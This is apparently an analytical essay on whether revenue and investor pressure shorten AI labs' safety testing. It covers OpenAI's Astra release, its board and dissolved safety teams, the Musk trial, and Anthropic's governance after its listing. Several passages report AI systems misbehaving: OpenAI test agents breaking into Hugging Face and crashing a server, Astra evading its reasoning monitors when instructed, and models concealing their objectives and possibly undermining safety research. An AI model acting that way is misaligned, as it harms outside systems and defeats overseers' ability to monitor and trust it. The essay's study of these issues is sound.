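OpenAI has also slowed down to address catastrophic risks. In summer 2026, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, a stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks. It held back its largest run until August 28.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its protections. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the computing it monitored. OpenAI released Astra to selected organizations on September 3 and promised that ChatGPT subscribers, businesses and developers would get access within days,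 according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI kept a more capable product from paying customers while it worked on safeguards, but the delay was fairly short and followed an incident that the company could hardly ignore. OpenAI also released Astra knowing that the model could sometimes evade the systems monitoring its reasoning when testers told it to. The company argued that Astra behaved better overall than its predecessor.

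Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff could use it. Testing before internal use matters because a model that might escape human control is dangerous once staff start using it, even if it never reaches consumers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before internal use, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Outside testers can also work independently of launches. METR spent a month in early 2026 assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

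### Google's release record

Google earns enough from search advertising that it doesn't need Gemini subscriptions to stay in business, but it has still published safety information late. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and said this was because the release was experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later, when people were already using the model. OpenAI took longer to publish GPT-4o's system card.

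In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Each model could still have had more than two weeks of testing, because testing periods can overlap. For example, a lab that tests every model for eight weeks can release one every two weeks if it always has four in testing. The risk is that the same testers have to divide their attention among several models. Google has not published the dates that would show how it scheduled its testing.

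Google's record shows that a lab can hurry releases without needing its chatbot to make money. Consumer revenue may still be a reason for the hurry, because people who ask ChatGPT a question may not search for the answer on Google. Releasing better models quickly is one way for Google to protect its enormous consumer business.

### Whether faster releases need less testing

Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse. Automated tests can now cover in hours what once took people weeks, and a lab can reuse safeguards it has already checked. But automated tests measure danger only indirectly, so OpenAI supplements them with deep dives. The framework also treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. And as annawang points out, some problems appear only over long tasks or when many agents work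 together.

Labs can also argue that small, frequent releases are safer than large, rare ones. If something goes wrong, the lab has fewer changes to search through and can readily restore the previous version. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering April 2025 update within days supports this. But small changes add up. Ten updates that each made a model 4% more capable by some measure would together make it 48% more capable. OpenAI's rules partly address this by requiring testing whenever a model could plausibly cross a threshold, however small the latest update.

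The argument works better for user harm than for catastrophic risk. Restoring an old version stops a chatbot from flattering people, but it can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with the new one. OpenAI seems to recognize the difference. According to the company, outside assessors reviewed its methods over several weeks as it prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and that OpenAI could therefore never fully withdraw.

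### Consumers or competitors

If competition shortens testing, hurried tests should cluster around rivals' launches, and labs that sell to businesses should hurry too. Both seem to be true. GPT-4o came out a day before Google's conference. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI's December 2025 code red came two weeks after a strong Google release, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, gave some outside testers a week or less in 2025. In November 2026, however, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

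The known testing periods have not clearly lengthened as OpenAI has shifted toward business customers, though they should have if consumer revenue was keeping them short. Astra took longer, but for a reason unrelated to the type of customer. This is weak evidence, because the figures are few and measure different things.

OpenAI gained both a huge consumer business and serious rivals in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the large fall in safety testing time between the two models doesn't show whether consumer revenue was the cause.

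Worries about unsafe releases extend beyond the lab with the larger consumer business. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November 2026, employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared that unreleased models were too unsafe to release. More than two dozen people told Mills that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast.

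Consumer revenue may still have intensified particular races, since OpenAI and Google are partly competing for the same users. To measure that effect, a lab would have to publish when testers received the final version of each model, then compare launches aimed at consumers with those aimed at developers. The closest available comparison is between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that METR tested for two weeks, and the more general GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested for eight days. But METR and SecureBio were looking for different dangers, so the difference in testing time may have nothing to do with the intended customers.

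## OpenAI's board, its safety teams and the Musk trial

OpenAI's executives can overrule employees who want to postpone a release, as they did with GPT-5.2. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can overrule the executives. The company has also had research teams that worked on long-term dangers instead of products. Much of the evidence on whether the nonprofit or these teams resisted commercial pressure comes from testimony that current and former directors and employees gave in April and May 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders.

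### The nonprofit and the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft invested $13 billion over the next four years. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. The board's directors had a duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive.

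Most directors did not work at the company, so they depended on its managers for information. Whatever their legal powers, they couldn't weigh a launch's risks beforehand if they learned of it only afterward. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure could resist investor pressure only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra.

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a separate panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. In 2022 Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the panel had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She said the model posed no large risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets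 more powerful."

The incident is better evidence that OpenAI's review process did not bind its largest investor than that OpenAI gave up safety for its own consumer business. Bing was Microsoft's product, and ChatGPT was not yet earning anything. The incident still fits the worry about consumer revenue, because Bing is a consumer product that earns money from advertising.

OpenAI's managers also launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board, according to two of its members at the time. Helen Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media and that she was used to not being informed, Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four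 children with him, so she had a reason to help his case, but Toner's account agrees with hers.

The managers may not have thought they needed approval, because they saw ChatGPT as a quick demonstration and developers could already use similar models. Even so, OpenAI created its consumer business without a decision by the people responsible for weighing it against the mission.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

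On November 17, 2023, the board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but it gave no examples. Many people assumed that the directors were alarmed by a dangerous new model or by how fast OpenAI was commercializing its work.

Most of the evidence suggests that safety was not why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, wrote days later that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development.

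The former directors gave a similar explanation under oath. McCauley listed complaints from senior leaders, resistance to oversight and lies. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, and that Mira Murati, then its technology chief, said Altman did not always tell the truth.

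Altman's candor was also relevant to safety, though. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If that is true, directors who doubted Altman's honesty also had reason to doubt that safety reviews were taking place. But this doesn't mean the board chose safety over revenue when it dismissed him, since a board might dismiss a chief executive it couldn't trust even if the organization sold nothing.

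Altman's return is better evidence of commercial pressure. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The dismissal had also put in doubt a deal in which employees expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and McCauley and Toner left the board.

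The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff and its main investor. Some employees may have been loyal to Altman or angry that nobody had explained the decision. To the extent that money mattered, the relevant factors were the value of shares and Microsoft's backing, which fits the explanation based on capital better than the one based on consumer revenue. ChatGPT's subscribers mattered indirectly, because the product's success had helped make the shares valuable.

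### The safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

| Team | Work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Keeping AI far more capable than people under human control | Dissolved in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Studying the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Dissolved in late 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Dissolved in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |

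In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem its Superalignment team worked on. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20%.

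The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, equal to 20% of OpenAI's 2023 total. If the company's capacity grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Leike's complaint is some of the most direct evidence that commercial priorities hurt OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk, because he had led that work and specifically described a shortage of computing power. But "products" can mean business services as well as ChatGPT, and it isn't publicly known who got the computing power his team lacked. Some of it may have gone to training better models, which OpenAI would have needed to compete for any kind of customer.

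Campbell worked on the AGI Readiness team and testified that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. At the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving the team. Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left. She told the court that OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission without such work, Piedmont Exedra reports.

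OpenAI says the work continues elsewhere. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's safety committee, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety and that other teams now do some of the dissolved teams' research, according to Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge. Without a comparable count from 2023, this figure doesn't show whether safety work has grown or shrunk. Moving researchers to other teams can also change what they work on, and it ends the separation of tasks that Holmström and Milgrom's model supports.

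OpenAI reorganized again two months after Kolter testified. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, announced he was leaving, and the company put safety and research under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Combining the two could give safety staff earlier access to new models, but their boss is now also responsible for making those models more capable. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team the same month. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

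These reorganizations continued as the consumer share of OpenAI's revenue fell, which is modest evidence that something else caused them, such as competition or the leaders' preferences.

### Sworn testimony without a ruling on the mission

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk wanted the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion and both men to be removed. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. The safety testimony therefore covers whatever helped one side's case. Musk also owned a competing lab, xAI.

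Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. OpenAI's lawyers also asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed that much computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission."

Altman disagreed, testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm, that his $38 million in donations came without conditions, and that he was suing to damage a competitor. Molo attacked Altman's credibility by asking if he always told the truth. "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," Altman replied,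 according to Ruwitch (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.

Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on how nonprofits should behave. Molo asked him to assume that the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true. Schizer said a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Because his answer relied on that assumption, it is not evidence that Altman skipped the review.

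Schizer also thought the nonprofit had given up value in its deals with Microsoft without properly assessing what it received in return. A Microsoft lawyer asked him which part of its mission the nonprofit couldn't afford to pursue with a stake worth about $200 billion. Schizer replied that it could have had even more money.

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Michigan Public, 2026, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*), and Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. The witnesses' accounts are still sworn evidence, but the court never determined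 which were accurate.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

Altman's dismissal and return prompted OpenAI to seek a new corporate structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must normally weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in exchange for commitments from OpenAI. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

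The nonprofit also kept the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024, OpenAI had given this committee the power to delay launches, as Peters reported in The Verge. The committee can halt a release even if the model has stayed within OpenAI's own risk limits, under the terms published in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be a director of the corporation.

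Another term requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. For example, if a four-week delay would cost OpenAI $400 million in subscriptions (both numbers are invented) but give engineers time to fix a weakness in a model's safeguards, the directors could not count the stockholders' loss when deciding whether to delay. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost income against the danger.

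In practice, the money could still affect the directors' decision. Altman testified that OpenAI needs enormous sums to carry out its mission. A director who agrees with him could see losing the $400 million as harm to the mission and vote for the launch. The term also applies to directors, but managers and product teams choose most versions of a chatbot without involving the board.

It is also unclear what counts as a safety issue. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns", and Fortune (2025) reported that it can also halt the release of a chatbot that would harm people's mental health. But when OpenAI's testers objected to the flattering April 2025 update, the company treated their concerns as matters of tone and style. If it classified a similar objection that way again, the directors might never see it, and the ban on considering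 profit would not apply.

### Evidence that the committee has used its powers

People disagreed from the start about how much the terms would matter. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, said the terms were meant to give the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

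Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that has criticized the restructuring, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript and accepts it as proof that the committee has used its power.

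As of September 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long or why, so it is unknown how much resistance the committee overcame. A two-day wait for a missing test result would cost the company little money, and managers would have no reason to object. A two-month delay to a ChatGPT update likely to be popular would be much stronger evidence that the committee had overcome resistance. The delays may also have come before the October 2025 agreements, since the committee could already request delays before then.

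OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, but this doesn't clearly count as a third case. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company attributed the decision to its Preparedness Framework. It did not credit the committee.

The break-in at Hugging Face that summer is less encouraging. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but decided they didn't need to stop it, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's report. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible.

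OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody did, the directors were left uninformed, as they were in 2022 when they learned about ChatGPT from social media. The incident happened during internal tests, and no consumer launch depended on them, so it is evidence of weak oversight of catastrophic risk but very little evidence about the effect of consumer revenue.

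Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee supervise the company, even though the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If that description is accurate, the committee has to rely on the company it supervises for information.

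The law adds only limited protection. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of safety rules, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European law. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million each time it breaks these rules. But they are narrower than the Preparedness Framework, according to Not For Private Gain. They mostly cover models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, and they don't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model's safeguards are enough. OpenAI can therefore drop some of its stricter promises without breaking the rules that carry the fine.

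### How independent the committee is

When OpenAI restructured, the committee had four members, and all except Kolter were also directors of the corporation. Those three have to ignore stockholders' interests on safety matters but weigh them on almost everything else. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on these duties. The nonprofit has a financial interest too, since its wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares.

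According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Adam D'Angelo, who was on the original committee, runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead a bank and a financial services company that use OpenAI's products. These ties mostly involve business customers, so earning a larger share of revenue from businesses would not remove this kind of conflict and might add to it.

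On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped develop the method of training models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. He is not a director of the corporation, so his appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics of the restructuring, calls the appointment the bare minimum and says the timing looked like public relations after the Hugging Face incident.

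Christiano is an unusual choice if OpenAI wanted only reassurance, because he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Outsiders can't yet apply that standard to the committee's two formal delays because they don't know which launches were delayed or what OpenAI fixed in the meantime.

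## Investor agreements and stock market filings

OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general bar its directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when they decide safety matters. In 2019 the company had voluntarily capped what investors could earn, but it later removed the caps to raise more money.

Investment agreements specify which events release money and which let investors withhold it or take it back, so they can help distinguish between possible causes of a lab's behavior. The known conditions in OpenAI's main agreements concern profits, corporate structure, a stock market listing and AGI. None of them releases money when ChatGPT reaches a certain number of subscribers, which would link funding directly to consumers.

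### Capped returns and the "spirit of a donation"

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. It also warned investors that they would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. The company's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and it might never make one.

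Under these terms, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the stake became worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap removed the investor's reason to want OpenAI to take extra risks for returns above $1 billion, but it had no effect below that amount. An investor whose $10 million had grown to $200 million still gained from further growth.

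The warning probably protected safety more than the cap did. If OpenAI delayed a product for safety reasons, investors who had accepted that the mission came first had little basis to complain.

### Microsoft and the $100 billion definition of AGI

Microsoft's license, which dates from its first investment in 2019, covered only technology that OpenAI developed before reaching AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when it had reached AGI, so in principle the nonprofit could keep the most powerful systems from its largest investor.

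In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial definition of AGI. Under that definition, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The definition of AGI did not favor consumer growth, because profits from selling to banks would count as much as profits from ChatGPT subscribers. It also had little to do with danger, since a model that could help design a pathogen would not count as AGI unless it could also earn an enormous amount of money. Microsoft would keep its rights to the technology until a model met the definition.

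### Funding that depended on a restructuring or a listing

OpenAI's later investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap, and some made their money conditional on getting them.

| Agreement | Event that affects the money | What it rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 round, $6.6 billion | Investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years | A new corporate structure |
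| SoftBank-led round, March 2025, up to $40 billion | The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 | A new corporate structure |
| Amazon, February 2026, up to $50 billion | $35 billion depended on conditions that reportedly included a listing or AGI | A listing or technical progress |

None of these conditions required ChatGPT to gain users. Consumer growth still helped OpenAI raise the money, and the company cited ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users when it announced the SoftBank-led round. But a lab with fast-growing business sales could have attracted investors on the same terms.

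OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from SoftBank if the attorneys general blocked the restructuring or delayed it past SoftBank's deadline. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle with them, so the investors' condition may have indirectly helped the attorneys general obtain their safety terms.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. If the deadline had caused that autumn's push for more ChatGPT users, the push should have eased afterward. But Altman declared his code red about five weeks later, citing competition from Google. This is only modest evidence against the view that a need for capital drove the push, because OpenAI still needed far more money than SoftBank had promised.

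### What the October 2025 recapitalization changed

In the restructuring, OpenAI replaced its capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the rest. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares, which would become valuable if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

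Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received everything above the caps on investors' returns. As an ordinary shareholder, it benefits sooner from moderate success but gives up most of the gains if profits are extremely large. Removing the caps also gives investors a reason to want unlimited growth.

OpenAI and Microsoft also changed the AGI clause in their agreement. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer withhold a new system from Microsoft just by declaring it AGI. The change could affect catastrophic-risk safety, but it has no particular connection to consumer revenue.

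### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Before a US company first sells shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business, risks and ownership. OpenAI has not published one. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and completed its offering on November 20, at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

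Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
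| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

Anthropic's co-founders hold a single Class F share that lets them outvote everyone else on most matters. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

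A fund that thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety therefore can't vote out the company's leaders. It can sell its shares, though, and a lower share price would reduce the wealth of the people who do have votes. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion at that price.

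The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on the founders. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect four of the seven directors, while shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trustees choose their own successors, who serve renewable one-year terms, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. Zinner notes that one of its four seats is subject to an additional approval requirement. In early October, before the listing, one trust seat was vacant, leaving the board with three trust directors and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) states that the chief executive could break a tie. Dario Amodei could then have won a vote against all of the trust's directors with the support of the other two non-trust directors.

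Of the four current trustees, one runs a health charity, one runs a national security think tank, one once led the US Federal Reserve, and one studies physics at Harvard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who aren't AI researchers can still appoint directors willing to delay a launch, but they may find it harder to judge whether those directors are asking the right questions.

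### How the trust can be overruled

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' role is probably why the Class E stock exists. It carries votes on only a few matters and no money, and employees lose it if they join a competitor, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

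This seems to have moved power away from outside investors. When Anthropic created the trust, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes an earlier charter with thresholds as high as 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own shares. The charter in force just before the listing had no such override, and loops presumed that the trust's own agreement, then private, contained one.

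In November 2023, OpenAI's employees defeated the company's board without a formal vote, by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role. They may use it to protect the company's mission, since many joined out of concern about AI risk, but they also own stock that could lose value if the trust's directors stopped a major release. The arrangement will work as a safety measure only if enough employees would accept that loss.

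### What Anthropic tells investors about safety and profit

Anthropic says on the cover of its S-1 that it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This requirement is weaker than the rule OpenAI's directors must follow on safety.

Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that the duty gives directors "legal latitude" to consider wider effects when, for example, they decide whether to release a model. Directors may delay a release because of these effects, but the duty does not force them to. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these effects against stockholders' interests, so a person harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not use the duty to sue the company. Anthropic wrote that the latitude would not be enough,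 so it added the trust.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. Because the models increasingly do safety research, a misaligned one could undermine the work meant to detect it.

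Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors who later lose money, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety became expensive. They are still useful to managers who want to delay a release, because investors bought the stock after being warned.

The filing also describes how Anthropic's principles have already affected its business. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or buy elsewhere. However, the dispute is about limits on use and doesn't show how the company would treat a launch date.

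Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is trying to sound like a normal company and is playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He reads the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down AI development unless the whole industry did. Later in November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so at least in this case it was more willing to slow down than he had concluded. The delay also fits the prediction that pressure on a lab eases once new money arrives, because Anthropic had just raised about $117 billion after fees.

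According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. This conflicts with its warnings that models may undermine safety research and become harder to measure. The plan gives Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, a commercial reason to accept more catastrophic risk, and that reason would exist even if it had no consumer subscribers.

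### Suppliers whose money depends on growth

Some of the contracts that Anthropic filed with its S-1 link its funding to growth more directly than any known OpenAI agreement does. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted. Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips.

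The listing removed some of these conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. That money counted toward the $20 billion it had still been due to provide if certain conditions were met. AMD paid $2.5 billion of its commitment in the same way. Zinner points out that suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

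Anthropic also has to pay for computing power it has already ordered. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion over several years, with about $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. If those first-year payments were spread evenly, about $8.2 billion would come due during a six-week delay. That figure is not the cost of the delay, because the company could still use much of the capacity to earn revenue from existing models. But bills that large give managers a strong reason to worry about anything that slows sales.

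These terms fit the capital explanation much better than the consumer revenue explanation, because Google's condition gives Anthropic as much reason to hurry a coding model for banks as a chatbot for students.

### Brockman's memo

On December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's main metric. The term means expected future revenue converted into its value today, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report on the memo.

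The same day, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had ended November at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target. That puts the target at about $62 billion. Shares in AI companies fell after the report. OpenAI responded by citing growth in its business sales and advertising.

Brockman asked employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. Constantin reports that he described weekly users as one of several "proxy metrics" that "require a second step to turn into revenue". He also told staff to plan most projects over about six months, because "two years is an eternity in AI".

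The change in metric from weekly users to revenue weakens one part of the argument that consumer revenue harms safety. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a flattering model that brings them back every day is worth less to a team judged on revenue than to one judged on weekly users. Such a model can still bring in revenue, because free users see ads and some later subscribe. OpenAI also still plans to increase its weekly users, according to a person familiar with the matter.

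*When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026) quotes Brockman as writing that OpenAI would "sometimes build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone. This could help safety if OpenAI learns how a small group of identifiable customers uses a powerful model before it reaches more than a billion people, though the ability to pay is weak evidence that a customer is careful or honest.

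The six-month horizon may matter more for catastrophic-risk safety than the choice of metric. Research on controlling a future model can take years and earn no revenue by itself. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term work, including drug development and keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier, but press accounts of the memo don't mention safety research. He also wrote that using computing power more efficiently would free more of it to earn revenue. OpenAI's former Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power even before revenue became the main metric.

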